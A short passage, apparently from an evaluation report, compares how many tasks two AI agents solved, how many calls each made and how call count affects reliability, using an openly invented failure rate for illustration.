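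GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 tasks that required the most inference, but GPT-6 Astra averaged 26 calls while Kimi-K3.1-Pro averaged 62. In successful attempts, an average of 52% of GPT-6 Astra's calls were useful by this measure, compared with 34% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The list may omit some useful exploration, so a call that wasn't counted as useful may still have helped.

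The number of calls affects reliability as well as cost, because any call can fail. If 1% of calls failed at random (an invented rate), an agent that made 26 calls per attempt would complete 77% of its attempts without a failed call, and one that made 62 would complete 54% without one.
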